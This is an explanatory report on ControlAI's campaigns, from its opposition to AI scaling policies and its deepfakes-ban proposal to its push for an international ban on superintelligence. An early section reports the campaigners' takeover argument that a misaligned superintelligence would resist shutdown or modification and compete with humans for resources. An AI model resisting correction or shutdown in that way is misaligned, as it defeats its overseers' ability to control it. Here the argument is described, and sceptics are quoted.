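# ControlAI's Ban Deepfakes campaign and its strategy on AI extinction risk

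## 2023: ControlAI begins by opposing the scaling of frontier AI

ControlAI is a London non-profit that campaigns for an international ban on superintelligence, by which it means AI systems more intelligent than all of humanity combined. Andrea Miotti founded it in October 2023. Its leaders think superintelligence could kill every human, a danger they call extinction risk. Yet from December 2023 to June 2024, the group campaigned for a ban on deepfakes, which are AI-generated voices, images and videos that pass for real recordings of people who never agreed to them.

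ControlAI's first two campaigns, in the last months of 2023, both concerned frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. They are the best evidence of what ControlAI wanted before it took up deepfakes. Its earlier aims matter because a campaign against a present harm can be seen as a way to make later regulation of advanced AI easier to win or, less charitably, as using that harm as a pretext, and both views depend on what ControlAI wanted beforehand.

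### The founders and Conjecture

Miotti came from Conjecture, an AI safety company. According to *Andrea Miotti*, a profile in the business directory The Org, he had been its head of strategy and governance since June 2022, and before that a technology policy consultant in Brussels. Conjecture's *Our Story* recounts that Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour started the company in March 2022. Leahy and Black had earlier co-founded EleutherAI, a community that built some of the largest open-source language models of the time, so they had practical experience of scaling models.

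Leahy, then Conjecture's chief executive, was the best-known voice of the new campaign. He was already lobbying, and *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, an outside assessment of Conjecture, mentions his frequent outreach to British policymakers. He advised ControlAI until 2026, when he became its US director. Alfour is also an adviser, according to the introduction to his 2025 interview on the Clearer Thinking podcast, *Is AI going to ruin everything?*

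The group did not advertise these ties at first. In October 2023 Eric Neyman, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), complained in a comment on *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (Leahy and Alfour, 2023) that ControlAI was anonymous, and asked Leahy and Alfour to disclose any connection. Another commenter, Peter Barnett, pointed out that the website now named Miotti, "also working at Conjecture", as the campaign's director, which it had not done on 18 October. The anonymity was brief, but the group was attacking named people's proposals during that time.

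### Why they expect superintelligence to be lethal

The argument starts from scaling. Companies make models more capable by training them with more computing power and data, but they cannot reliably predict what a larger model will be able to do. If they continue, they may build a system that is better than people at science, business, politics and manipulation. Nobody knows how to control such a system, a premise that ControlAI's *About Us* makes central to the group's case. If the system's goals differ from ours, it has reason to resist anyone who tries to switch it off or change it, because either could stop it from achieving those goals. It would also have uses for resources that people need. Humans would be competing with a more capable system, and could die out as a side effect of its actions even if it bore them no malice.

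In a TIME interview, *To Stop AI Killing Us All, First Regulate Deepfakes*, Leahy made the argument by asking what happens if you build something smarter than humans, don't know how to control it, and then mass-produce it.

Alfour also worries that AI, even without goals of its own, speeds up all technology, including the kinds that can end civilisation. In the Clearer Thinking interview, he described a graph of the blast radius of the biggest bomb a million dollars can buy, plotted over time. At some point the radius covers the whole Earth, and he doubts that our institutions could prevent a detonation.

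Sceptics dispute a middle step of the first argument. The computer scientist Yann LeCun, for example, holds that a superintelligent machine would have no built-in desire for self-preservation. The argument also assumes that control will remain unsolved for as long as scaling continues, which is a forecast no one can prove.

In *Taking control*, Miotti (2023) proposed in October that governments reduce the danger from scaling by limiting it. He wanted a worldwide ban on training any model with more than 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP, the calculations that make up a training run), which he put at about the size of ChatGPT. A single international institution would be exempt from the ban and would do the research on control. Companies would also have to show regulators that a system was safe before exceeding a second, lower threshold. He also wanted governments to be able to halt a training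 run or withdraw a model in an emergency, and to rehearse doing so.

### Responsible scaling policies

The AI companies proposed a different remedy. In September 2023, Anthropic, one of the leading developers, and ARC's evaluations team each published a version of what they called a responsible scaling policy. Under such a policy, the company defines levels of dangerous capability in advance, such as being of real help to someone making a biological weapon, and tests its models for those capabilities as they grow. Development continues until a model reaches one of these levels, and the company must then have the matching safeguards in place before it goes further.

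ControlAI objected to that last part. Miotti argued that the policies reverse the burden of proof that applies in fields such as nuclear power. The builder of a reactor has to show that it is safe, whereas under a scaling policy an AI model counts as safe until a test shows otherwise. He thought the tests could not establish safety because nobody has a complete list of dangerous capabilities to test for. The safeguards for the highest levels did not exist, and Anthropic admitted that it did not yet know what they would be. No outsider could enforce the policy, and a company could set it aside if it judged that a reckless competitor was getting ahead. One further charge, that the policies did not oblige a company to say whether it would pause, was too strong, because Anthropic's first policy did commit it to pausing if its safeguards fell behind.

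Leahy and Alfour also accused many people in AI safety of lying. They wrote that these people privately believed all progress towards human-level AI should stop, but publicly endorsed scaling policies because these seemed achievable. This standard of honesty is demanding, and it was awkward for ControlAI, which turned within weeks to deepfakes, a cause on which agreement was easy to reach.

The people under attack replied in the comments. Paul Christiano, the founder of ARC, said he had never hidden his views. He agreed that building AI later and more slowly would lower the risk, but thought this was costly and politically hard, and would need clearer evidence of danger. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic said he would press a button to stop progress for 50 years if he had one, but did not think a generic government pause was good policy.

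Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gave the most specific reply to Leahy and Alfour. He put the chance of catastrophe at 35%, or 25% if the US government paused scaling by executive order in 2024. He put it at 5% if a competent regulator enforced something like a scaling policy by law, and at 3% if there were a full international halt, including hardware, for ten years or more. He called these numbers "not well considered", but they show where he disagreed with Leahy and Alfour. A pause on scaling alone leaves chips and algorithms improving, so developers could catch up quickly once it ended.

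This is a good reply to the demand for a simple pause, but a weaker defence of the policies that existed in October 2023. Those policies were voluntary and no regulator enforced them, so ControlAI's complaint about enforcement was sound. Companies still work under such policies in 2026. Anthropic had reached version 3.1 of its own by the time *Fighting scope and frame control from the frontier labs*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, appeared, and a California law that took effect in January requires the largest developers to publish a comparable framework.

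### The Bletchley Park summit

The British government's AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, prompted ControlAI's first campaign. "Responsible capabilities scaling" was on the agenda, and ControlAI feared that governments would endorse it.

ControlAI's *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling* is dated November to December 2023. This cannot be right, since the summit ended on 2 November. The website was up by 18 October, and the summit coverage in ControlAI's press list runs from 20 to 30 October. The campaign therefore ran from the second half of October through the summit. The listed dates match the group's next campaign, on the EU AI Act, and someone probably copied them from there.

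When ControlAI was a few weeks old, it hired a truck to circle Parliament Square, showing a video in which Christiano gave a 50% overall chance of doom. The back of the truck carried the words "Responsible Scaling: No checks, No limits, No control". Neyman took this as an attack on Christiano. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought it mostly used him as a credible source for the number. ControlAI also commissioned a YouGov poll of British voters, in which 74% wanted the government to stop AI from reaching superhuman capabilities and 60% backed a global ban on AI smarter than humans, according to *Updates from Campaign for AI Safety (2023)*. A headline of 24 October in the press list reads "Voters want deepfakes ban", followed by the result on superhuman AI. ControlAI was therefore publicising the two subjects together before the deepfakes campaign began.

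ControlAI claims four achievements for these weeks, the first being that it made AI front-page news in Britain. It lists eight items in eleven days, including pieces in the Guardian, the Sun and the Daily Mail. This is a real success for a new group, though a summit of world governments would have drawn reporters anyway. Several headlines gave a one-in-four chance that AI destroys humanity. On its campaign page, ControlAI likewise says the major AI labs admit to a 10–25% chance of AI "wiping out humanity". In Miotti's own paper, the figure comes from one person, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and refers to a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, which need not kill everyone.

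The second claim is that ControlAI "ensured" that the summit's communiqué endorsed neither scaling nor scaling policies. *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety* warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and asks developers for safety testing and transparency, but it does not mention scaling. However, ControlAI offers no evidence that a draft ever did, so there is nothing to show that the campaign changed the text.

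Third, the group says that it reversed the endorsement of scaling policies, to the point that Prime Minister Rishi Sunak refused to use the term when asked. The group is the only source for the Sunak story, and it gives no date, occasion or transcript. The larger claim of a reversal is wrong, because the British government did not withdraw its paper of 27 October, which listed responsible capability scaling among its recommended practices. In May 2024, at the follow-up summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish such policies. Sunak did say at the end of the Bletchley meeting that "binding requirements" would probably be necessary, but that for now it was better to move quickly without laws, as LBC's *Rishi Sunak announces agreement with tech firms to vet AI models* (2023) reported.

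The last claim is that Sunak gave a speech recognising AI as a major extinction risk. He did raise the subject on 26 October (UK government, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, 2023), quoting the statement in which hundreds of experts had called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. But he also described loss of control as the most unlikely and extreme case, told people not to lose sleep over it, and said that Britain would not "rush to regulate". ControlAI probably did not prompt him to raise the subject. Milligan and Deutsch (2023), in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI*, reported on 19 October, a day before the first item in ControlAI's press list, that he was already pressing other governments to accept the phrase "catastrophic harm".

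Before the summit, Miotti wrote that an "adequate" result would require governments to acknowledge that continued frontier development poses an extinction risk and to agree in principle to limit scaling. They did neither, so by his test the summit was closer to "insufficient", his word for an outcome that left the companies to govern themselves.

### The EU AI Act

The second campaign began within weeks. The European Union was finishing its AI Act, and negotiators could not agree on how to regulate foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other companies build their products. The European Parliament wanted to impose legal duties on the models' developers, but in November France, Germany and Italy proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal commentary, attributed this proposal to pressure from two European developers,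 Aleph Alpha and Mistral, and objected that nobody would check whether companies followed the codes or punish those that did not.

Industry saw it as a question of competitiveness. DigitalEurope's *Joint statement* (2023) said that only 8% of European companies used AI, against an official target of 75%, and that Europe needed firms able to innovate with foundation models. ControlAI's *Campaign against exemptions for Foundation Models in the EU AI Act* countered that an exemption would leave the most powerful AI unregulated and also hurt small companies, because a start-up that built on someone else's model would be solely liable for harm the model caused.

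The exemption failed. Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023 that requires every developer of a general-purpose model to respect copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. Developers must also keep technical documentation, unless the model is free and open-source and not among the most powerful. ControlAI's *Campaign against Deepfakes* notes the special rules for models above a compute threshold, which is 10^25 FLOP. Above it, the law presumes that a model poses a systemic risk, and the developer must also test it adversarially, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. This was far weaker than the cap Miotti had proposed. The threshold is ten times higher, and a company that crosses it takes on extra duties but may keep scaling.

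ControlAI says that it "defeated" the exemption. It was on the winning side and may have helped a little, but it can show little evidence for the claim. The only item from these weeks in its press list is a Euronews report, Davies (2023), *The new EU AI Act is under threat from lobbyists*. The Parliament had backed duties for foundation models since June, before ControlAI existed. A group of AI experts wrote to the German government on 28 November to protest, and the Future of Life Institute, a much older organisation, argued against the exemption in *Protect the EU AI Act*.

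The rules are now law. Parliament approved the Act on 13 March 2024, and the member states approved it in May. The duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission has been able to fine developers for breaching these duties since 2 August 2026. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

When the negotiators reached agreement in December 2023, ControlAI was about two months old and had run two short campaigns, both aimed at the most powerful models and the companies that train them. In the second, it argued that a model's developer should be held responsible as well as the business that uses the model, an argument it would soon repeat about deepfakes.

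## December 2023 to June 2024: the campaign to ban deepfakes

In the deepfakes campaign, ControlAI extended its argument about developers' responsibility to everyone who helps make or spread a deepfake. It published a short version of its proposal on 31 January in the post *Disrupting The Deepfake Supply Chain* (2024). Miotti and his ControlAI colleague Akash Wasil gave the full version in February in *Combatting deepfakes* (Miotti and Wasil, 2024).

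### The proposal

Under ControlAI's definition, a non-consensual fake counts as a deepfake only if a reasonable person would mistake it for real. The definition excludes satire, memes and parody.

A government that adopted the proposal would make it a crime to create or spread a deepfake, and would let victims sue for damages. It would also make companies liable for negligence. A developer would have to show that it had used "reasonable techniques" to prevent deepfakes, which ControlAI spells out as follows:

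- The model cannot produce sexual deepfakes or fraudulent material, either because it lacks the ability or because it refuses.
- Users cannot easily get around these safeguards.
- The training data contains no illegal material, such as images of child sexual abuse.

Companies that give people access to a model, or rent out the computing power to run it, would have to watch for users who try to make deepfakes and cut off their access. Miotti and Wasil compare this to the rules that make banks verify their customers and report suspicious transactions. For developers, they cite GPS chips as a precedent, which manufacturers must design to stop working above certain speeds so that nobody can use them in weapons. A speed limit is easy to test, but they give no similar limit on how often a model may fail before its developer counts as negligent.

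Here the company would have to prove that it was careful, whereas in an ordinary negligence case the burden of proof is on the victim. Miotti had wanted the same reversal for frontier AI a few months earlier.

Miotti and Wasil also explain why they would not rely on watermarks, which are hidden signals that identify an image as AI-generated. Researchers at Harvard had shown that a determined attacker can remove them, and a woman in a fake pornographic video suffers even if the video is labelled. On a literal reading, though, ControlAI's own definition would exclude the labelled video from the ban, because a viewer who reads "AI-generated" will not mistake it for real. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* avoids this problem because it defines deepfakes by their purpose (sexual imagery, fraud and undermining democracy).

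In the United States, the law would also have to respect the First Amendment. Miotti and Wasil reply that copyright and defamation law already restrict speech, with exceptions for parody and commentary that a deepfakes law could copy. This is a reasonable defense of applying the law to people who make deepfakes. It is less helpful in defending the duties on developers, since an image model that refuses too many requests will also block lawful speech.

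### One image, from training to sharing

In October 2023, more than 30 girls at a New Jersey high school learned that male classmates had made sexual deepfakes of them. Miotti and Wasil use the case to show what their proposed law would change.

A developer first trains an image model on a huge collection of pictures. Researchers at Stanford found child sexual abuse material in one collection, LAION-5B, which developers had used to train Stable Diffusion and other popular models. The developer would be liable if it had not taken reasonable steps to keep such material out of the training data, or to stop the finished model from making fake nude images of real people.

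Training takes a lot of computing power, which developers usually rent from a cloud company such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google. The cloud company would be liable if it made no reasonable effort to detect misuse. In one of the report's examples, Civitai, a site for image models, lost its computing supplier after outside researchers found sexual material involving children in its data. The supplier acted voluntarily, and no law had required it to look for such material.

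Next, the boy needs access to the model, which he may get from the developer or from a website offering a version altered to make better deepfakes. A provider that runs the model on its own servers can log requests, refuse some of them and close accounts, and it would be liable if it failed to do so. The boy would commit a crime by making the image, as would a classmate who passed it on, and the girl could sue them both. Britain's Online Safety Act 2023, which Miotti and Wasil praised as a start, already required social media companies to remove such images.

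The chain breaks if the boy downloads a model and runs it on his own computer, because then no company can see what he is doing. Miotti and Wasil acknowledge that software "cannot be withdrawn" once people have downloaded it, so they would require providers to offer models only through online services from which the provider can exclude a user. Copies of models are already in circulation, so they cannot be right to predict that under their law malicious users could get deepfake technology only through these services. The rule would do more about future models, because in practice it would stop companies from releasing capable image models for anyone to download. The short versions of the proposal do not mention this large change for the whole industry.

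### Regulating the technology

Miotti and Wasil connect their proposal to "systemic regulation", a term they take from a 2023 paper by the legal scholars Yonathan Arbel, Matthew Tokson and Albert Lin. The term means regulating AI as a technology as well as its uses. A law on uses would punish the boy, while systemic regulation would also control how companies build and distribute the model, before anyone has misused it.

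The duties would fall on several companies that ControlAI had opposed in its earlier campaigns against scaling. The report's examples of developers include OpenAI and Google. The customer checks are also linked to frontier AI. Miotti and Wasil cite a 2023 proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim for cloud companies to check their customers so that governments can oversee frontier models. A cloud company that has to know who its large customers are and what they are doing could alert a regulator to a dangerous training run as well as to a deepfake site.

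The overlap is limited. The proposal does not cap the size of a model or require tests for dangerous capabilities other than making deepfakes, so a company could comply in full and continue to scale up its models.

In their conclusion, Miotti and Wasil call deepfakes one of the first clear cases in which rapid progress in AI threatens society. They write that lawmakers can reduce this threat while setting up "guardrails and processes" against later threats. For examples of other policies they consider needed, they cite two of their own papers from 2023, one on extinction risk and the other on a treaty to cap computing power. The word "extinction" appears in the report only in the title of the first paper, and "superintelligence" does not appear at all. Neither word appears in the January post or in the statement legislators signed.

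ControlAI did connect deepfakes to extinction risk on *Poll Results*, an undated page that invites readers to join the deepfakes campaign. There, the group accuses AI companies of racing towards "godlike AI" that their own executives admit could kill everyone. It adds that regulating the most advanced AI would "greatly reduce the existential risk" and also make deepfakes harder to create. But a legislator who read only the statement, the January post and the main text of the report would have found a case for regulating AI developers that didn't mention human extinction.

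### Where the figures come from

ControlAI wrote that sexual deepfakes increased by over 400% between 2022 and 2023, and deepfake fraud by 3,000%. Both figures come from fraud-prevention companies.

Miotti and Wasil attribute the first figure to Home Security Heroes, which Euronews (2023) described as a website that aims to protect people from online identity fraud. Its analysts counted 95,820 deepfake videos online in 2023, 98% of them pornographic. According to FactCheckNI's *Online safety in NI*, the total was 550% higher than in 2019. If the total had grown by 400% from 2022 to 2023, it would have grown by only about 30% from 2019 to 2022, so the 400% probably refers to the number of new videos made each year rather than the total.

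Another count gives a much lower growth rate. *Exponential Deepfake Porn is Out of Control And a Huge Security Risk* (Sjouwerman, 2023) cites a study shared with the magazine WIRED, which found 113,000 uploads to popular deepfake pornography sites in the first nine months of 2023, a rise of 54%. That is more than the total number of videos Home Security Heroes found. Sexual deepfakes were clearly multiplying, but the 400% figure is one of several estimates and depends on what the analysts counted.

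The fraud figure is weaker. Onfido (2023), a company that sells identity checks, reported 31 times as many deepfakes in 2023 as in 2022, an increase of 3,000%. It was counting attempts to fool the checks it runs for clients, not successful frauds or fraud in general. The count also started from a low base. Entrust's *Identity in the Age of Deepfakes* (2025), published after Entrust bought Onfido, dates the first deepfake attempt on Onfido's checks to 2021. In over 80% of the attacks on Onfido's video checks in 2023, the fraudster used a far cruder method, filming a video playing on a screen.

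The campaign's most solid number is the 86% support in Britain for a ban on non-consensual deepfakes. It comes from the YouGov poll of 2,086 adults that ControlAI commissioned before the Bletchley summit, conducted on 18 and 19 October 2023. Only 5% opposed a ban. In November, YouGov found majorities of 74% to 82% for a ban in France, Italy and Spain. ControlAI's *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (2023) also gives some evidence of support for the organisation's chain of liability, as distinct from a ban, since 79% thought technology companies should be liable for harms their technology causes.

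### Supporters

ControlAI reports that 64 British legislators endorsed its policy. The campaign's page lists 63, from both Houses of Parliament and the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. They include John McDonnell of the Labour left, Danny Kruger and Miriam Cates of the Conservative right, and Arlene Foster, a former leader of the Democratic Unionist Party. The statement calls for legal liability for "those that produce deepfake technology", so its signatories accepted the principle of making developers responsible, but it does not mention negligence, cloud companies or downloads.

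On the same page, ControlAI offered MPs a ready-made amendment and a full draft bill, which it had prepared with parliamentary lawyers. It also had a draft for the United States. The group counts these drafts among its achievements but does not claim that any legislator introduced them.

It also lists a motion in the Scottish Parliament that supported it by name. In the motion, *ControlAI Campaign* (Stewart, 2024), Kevin Stewart, a Scottish National Party member, asked the Parliament on 29 February to support the campaign's goals and to call on the British government to consider making developers liable for negligence. Stewart had signed ControlAI's statement, and 18 other members backed his motion. On 27 February, the political magazine Holyrood had carried an article that ControlAI paid for, *Deepfakes are a growing threat to our democracy and our privacy* (Toura, 2024). In it, Sophie Toura,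 a policy analyst at ControlAI, argued that the way to stop deepfakes was to regulate "a small number of well-funded AI companies and cloud providers".

A second motion, *Deepfakes and Intimate Image-based Abuse* (McNeill, 2024), followed in March, though ControlAI does not list it. It supported the goals of the ControlAI campaign "to regulate AI technology", so at least one supporter saw that the campaign was about more than fake images. The Scottish Parliament adopted neither motion. Any member can lodge one, and these two show that a few dozen politicians were sympathetic.

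ControlAI's remaining claim is that it "spearheaded" a global coalition, the Campaign to Ban Deepfakes, whose members came chiefly from outside the field of AI risk. It describes the membership accurately, since the members included the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the National Organization for Women, Equality Now and the children's charity Plan International. In *Combatting Deepfakes*, however, the Future of Life Institute says that it launched the campaign itself in February 2024, and names ControlAI as one of the supporters. Most members joined to protect women, children or performers, while the two organisations that claim credit for starting the coalition both work on the dangers of advanced AI.

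### The open letter

On 21 February 2024, Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, and his colleagues published an open letter called *Disrupting the Deepfake Supply Chain*. ControlAI had used the same title for its policy post three weeks earlier. Some of the wording is also almost identical. Both texts call deepfakes a "growing threat to society", ask governments to "impose obligations throughout the supply chain", and describe the creation of deepfakes as "fast, cheap, and easy".

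Either the letter drew on ControlAI's post or both drew on a common draft. According to the press release, PR Newswire's *More than 300 International Experts Release Open Letter* (2024), Critch was the lead author and ControlAI was among the groups that promoted the letter by email. ControlAI was probably also a source for the text, but there is no evidence that it ran the project. The letter appeared on OpenLetter.net. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who signed the letter, pays for the site.

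The letter's proposals are narrower than ControlAI's. Its penalties would apply only to people who "knowingly" create or spread harmful deepfakes, and it leaves out cloud companies. Developers and distributors would still have to prevent their products from making harmful deepfakes, and would be liable if users could too easily get around the safeguards. These terms attracted a wide range of signatories, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who both warn of extinction, and Joy Buolamwini, who is known for her work on bias in face recognition. Bloomberg Government's *Artificial Intelligence Stakeholders Call to Outlaw Deepfakes* (2024) reported that more than 850 people had signed within two days. The total later reached 1,655.

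### What became law

Britain has extended its law on sexual deepfakes in stages, starting with the people who share them. The Online Safety Act 2023 made it a crime to share sexual deepfakes without consent, according to Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026). In April 2024, during ControlAI's campaign, the Conservative government promised to criminalise making them without consent too, but it called an election before its bill passed. Parliament created that offence in 2025, along with a second offence of asking someone else to make such an image. Both took effect on 6 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Content moderation regulation in Data (Use and Access) Bill*.

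In January 2026, Grok, the AI tool on Elon Musk's platform X, faced allegations that it had produced many partly undressed images of real people, including women and children. According to Holder, a solicitor, the regulator Ofcom opened a formal investigation. On 12 January the government announced that it would make creating and requesting these images "priority offences", which platforms must actively work to prevent.

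The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* followed in April. Its section 99, in force since 29 June, is the closest British law comes to what ControlAI had asked for. It criminalises making, adapting or supplying a tool for generating fake intimate images, with a maximum sentence of three years in prison. Companies can commit the offence, and so can directors who consent to it. The accused has a defence if they prove they "took all reasonable steps" to prevent people from using the tool without the consent of the person shown. This is close to ControlAI's test, and the burden of proof again falls on the company.

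However, it probably does not bind most model developers. The offence applies only if a reasonable person would think the tool was made or supplied to generate intimate images. A "nudification" app clearly meets this condition. *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (Hanson and Levitt, 2026), in which the two ministers explain the clause, confirms that it covers AI models as well as apps. But a general-purpose image model has many other uses, and a court could easily find that its developer did not make it for this one. A website that unknowingly hosts such a tool is also not liable if it removes the tool promptly after learning of it, whereas ControlAI wanted providers to monitor their users.

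A separate offence, with a maximum sentence of five years, covers tools for making child sexual abuse images, but was not yet in force in July 2026. The Act also lets ministers extend online safety duties to AI services, including chatbots that the earlier law did not cover. This power could reach general-purpose models, but in June Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026) described it as only groundwork.

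There is no evidence that ControlAI caused any of this. Hanson and Levitt credit the ban on nudification tools to the government's strategy on violence against women, which predates the Grok scandal, and to an amendment by Baroness Bertin, who is not among the campaign's named supporters. Some of those supporters did work on the subject. Baroness Owen, for example, won changes to the law on intimate images, and Jess Phillips became the minister responsible for violence against women in July 2024. But they had their own reasons to act and may well have done the same without the campaign.

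American federal law restricts only the publishing and hosting of deepfakes. The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate deepfakes without consent and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a complaint, but it puts no duty on developers. The NO FAKES Act, which Miotti and Wasil had praised for making companies liable, was still a bill when its sponsors revised it in May 2026, according to *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*, from Senator Blackburn's office. Its endorsers included OpenAI and YouTube.

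The European Union's AI Act requires developers of generative systems to mark their output as artificial, a remedy that Miotti and Wasil had rejected as inadequate. A 2024 directive on violence against women also requires member states to criminalise the publication of sexual deepfakes by June 2027. After the Grok scandal, the European Commission opened an investigation into X, and in March 2026 the European Parliament voted to ban AI systems that undress people without their consent. The Parliament's text exempted systems with effective safeguards, so the ban could apply to developers of general-purpose systems without such safeguards. Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed on a version of the ban in May.

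The new bans cover only sexual images, but ControlAI wanted to outlaw other deepfakes too. Its report included a fake phone call in which Joe Biden told New Hampshire Democrats not to vote, and more than 100 fake advertisements in which Rishi Sunak promoted an investment scam. Someone who made these today could face charges under election or fraud law, as they could in 2024, but none of the new bans would make the tool's developer liable for failing to prevent them.

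## June 2024 to September 2026: from deepfakes to a ban on superintelligence

According to ControlAI's *Superintelligence Campaign*, the new campaign began in June 2024, the month the deepfakes campaign ended. Its first big product was *A Narrow Path*, a plan to stop anyone from building superintelligence for at least 20 years, which Miotti and his co-authors published in October.

### A Narrow Path

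The plan has three phases. In Phase 0, Safety, countries would immediately pass laws and set up institutions that keep superintelligence from being built. In Phase 1, Stability, they would create international bodies so that the restrictions survive rivalry between states and attempts by rogue developers. In Phase 2, Flourishing, scientists would use the time gained to learn how to measure intelligence and engineer AI that is safe by design, so that people could eventually have very powerful AI and still control it.

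Phase 0 sets four conditions. AI systems must not improve other AI systems, since that could make capabilities grow faster than people can follow. They must not be able to escape the environment they run in. Nobody may build "unbounded" systems, whose abilities the developer cannot determine in advance. General intelligence must stay below superhuman level.

ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* lists the national policies that follow from this. A country would ban the deliberate development of superintelligence and prohibit dangerous capabilities such as hacking and automated AI research. Before running a system, a company would have to demonstrate that the system will not use a forbidden capability. Advanced development would require a licence. Like Miotti's 2023 proposal, the plan uses computing power as a rough measure of how capable a model will be. It also keeps his idea of a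 single international laboratory, now called GUARD, that would continue advanced research forbidden to its competitors.

Readers on the forum LessWrong raised several objections. One pointed out that monitoring large data centres does little to stop better algorithms, which let a developer reach the same capability with less computing power. A year earlier, Greenblatt had seen the same weakness in a pause on scaling. Over 20 years, regulators would have to keep lowering their computing thresholds, which would bring ever smaller companies and laboratories under regulation.

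Another reader thought the rule against AI improving AI would prevent few disasters, and would be either too unpopular to pass or too weak to matter. The plan's authors replied that the rule covers only "found systems", which a computer finds by mathematical optimisation, and exempts software that people write themselves. But a commenter noted that developers use such optimisation to produce ChatGPT and nearly every other useful AI system. The exemption helps ordinary programmers but does little for the AI industry, so the rule would still be expensive.

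A third reader checked each claim in the introduction and found support for only about half of them. The introduction cited an article about an IQ test given to ChatGPT in March 2023 as evidence that people can create AI to rival humanity. The reader thought this claim was probably true anyway. ControlAI had been similarly careless with its statistics on deepfakes.

### What carries over from the deepfakes proposal

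*A Narrow Path* treats companies much as the deepfakes proposal did. Both would place duties on developers before anyone is harmed and require companies to prove that they have complied. Cloud companies would look for customers who make deepfakes under the deepfakes proposal and help shut down dangerous models under *A Narrow Path*.

The deepfakes proposal, however, targets negligence, so a developer that takes reasonable precautions may build whatever it likes. *A Narrow Path* would make some systems illegal however careful the developer is, and would require prior permission for others. The newer plan also limits computing power and depends on a treaty. A country acting alone can protect some of its citizens by banning deepfakes, but banning superintelligence would still leave it in danger from one built abroad.

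Suppose a company has trained a general-purpose model with 10^25 FLOP, the amount at which European law presumes a systemic risk, and wants to train a successor with ten times as much compute. To comply with the deepfakes proposal, it removes illegal images from the training data, trains the model to reliably refuse deepfake requests, and offers it only through an online service. Its cloud provider finds no sign of misuse.

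The company has now met every requirement and may begin training. It could even go on to train a model a thousand times larger. Most of these duties would not apply to a model that produces only text and code, although such a model might be very good at hacking or AI research.

*A Narrow Path* would require the company to get a licence for the successor and to demonstrate in advance that the model will not hack or do AI research on its own. The company probably could not demonstrate this. Miotti had argued in 2023 that tests cannot establish that a frontier model is safe. If he was right, the second requirement alone would keep the company from running the model.

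### The Direct Institutional Plan

In March 2025, ControlAI published the Direct Institutional Plan, its method for getting such laws passed. The first step is to write policies against superintelligence and the technologies that lead to it. The second is to explain the danger to lawmakers, officials, journalists and the public, and ask them to take a position. ControlAI invites anyone to follow the plan independently.

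It works like a sales funnel. Staff write to a politician they do not know, brief them, and then ask them to sign a public statement. They next encourage supporters to speak or write about extinction risk, and later to arrange debates or propose laws. Miotti, Amadori and Alfour explain in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* that each stage is measured by a number, so that even a recent graduate can work on increasing it.

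In a second funnel, advertisements and videos bring members of the public to a mailing list, and ControlAI asks subscribers to contact their representatives. About 2% do so after a typical email. By April 2026, the list had 180,000 subscribers, and 30,000 people had sent more than 200,000 messages, most of them in the United States.

Unlike the deepfakes statement, the British statement mentions extinction, and does so in its first sentence. It says that superintelligence would compromise national and global security, but calls only for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". A British politician can therefore sign it without accepting a ban on superintelligence, which is ControlAI's main demand. ControlAI's Canadian statement goes further and calls for an international regime to prohibit superintelligence.

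### Results in Britain

More than 20 British parliamentarians had signed by the time ControlAI published the plan, after a pilot of under three months. The number reached 112 in February 2026, about 120 in April and 125 on 5 May. In August ControlAI's home page, *Superintelligent AI*, still listed "over 125", so growth had slowed. ControlAI also reported there that it had briefed more than 400 lawmakers in Britain, the United States, Canada and Germany since November 2024.

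Critics objected in February that only about 35 of the 112 were members of the House of Commons, and that signing a statement takes little effort. ControlAI answers that every public signature makes the next politician more willing to sign, and that it also counts what supporters do afterwards. By April it had recorded 21 speeches, articles or interviews in which British lawmakers it had briefed explicitly mentioned extinction risk or preventing superintelligence. That is progress beyond signatures, but it means most supporters had not yet taken this step.

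*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (2026), by lgonza and a co-author, is the fullest assessment. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff helped to found, and they declare the conflict of interest. They report that 93 of the 125 supporters sat at Westminster, divided almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 in the devolved legislatures, so roughly 46 of the 650 MPs had signed. Among politicians who took a meeting and were not already supporters, about half signed afterward, though those who agree to a meeting are probably more receptive than the rest.

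lgonza and the co-author compare ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and rank it at or near the top for speed. Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill, took about five and a half years to win 246 parliamentarians. The comparison flatters ControlAI somewhat because it counts peers and devolved legislators. On MPs alone, the People's Pledge, a campaign for a referendum on the EU, did better, with 87 in about a year. It had a far more familiar cause and a sympathetic press, however, and ControlAI had only about three people briefing British politicians.

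The assessment also says that ControlAI began in December 2024 with no parliamentary contacts. This is hard to believe, because 63 British legislators had signed its deepfakes statement only months earlier. John McDonnell signed both statements. *The Direct Institutional Plan* cites support from "high-ranking politicians", draft bills and international coalitions as evidence of what the group can do, and in 2025 these could hardly all have come from the new campaign. ControlAI's *2025 AI Action Plan Comments*, a submission to the American government, also lists its work on deepfakes and membership of the Campaign to Ban Deepfakes. The earlier campaign gave ControlAI at least some contacts and a record to point to, although most of the new signatures came from briefings about superintelligence.

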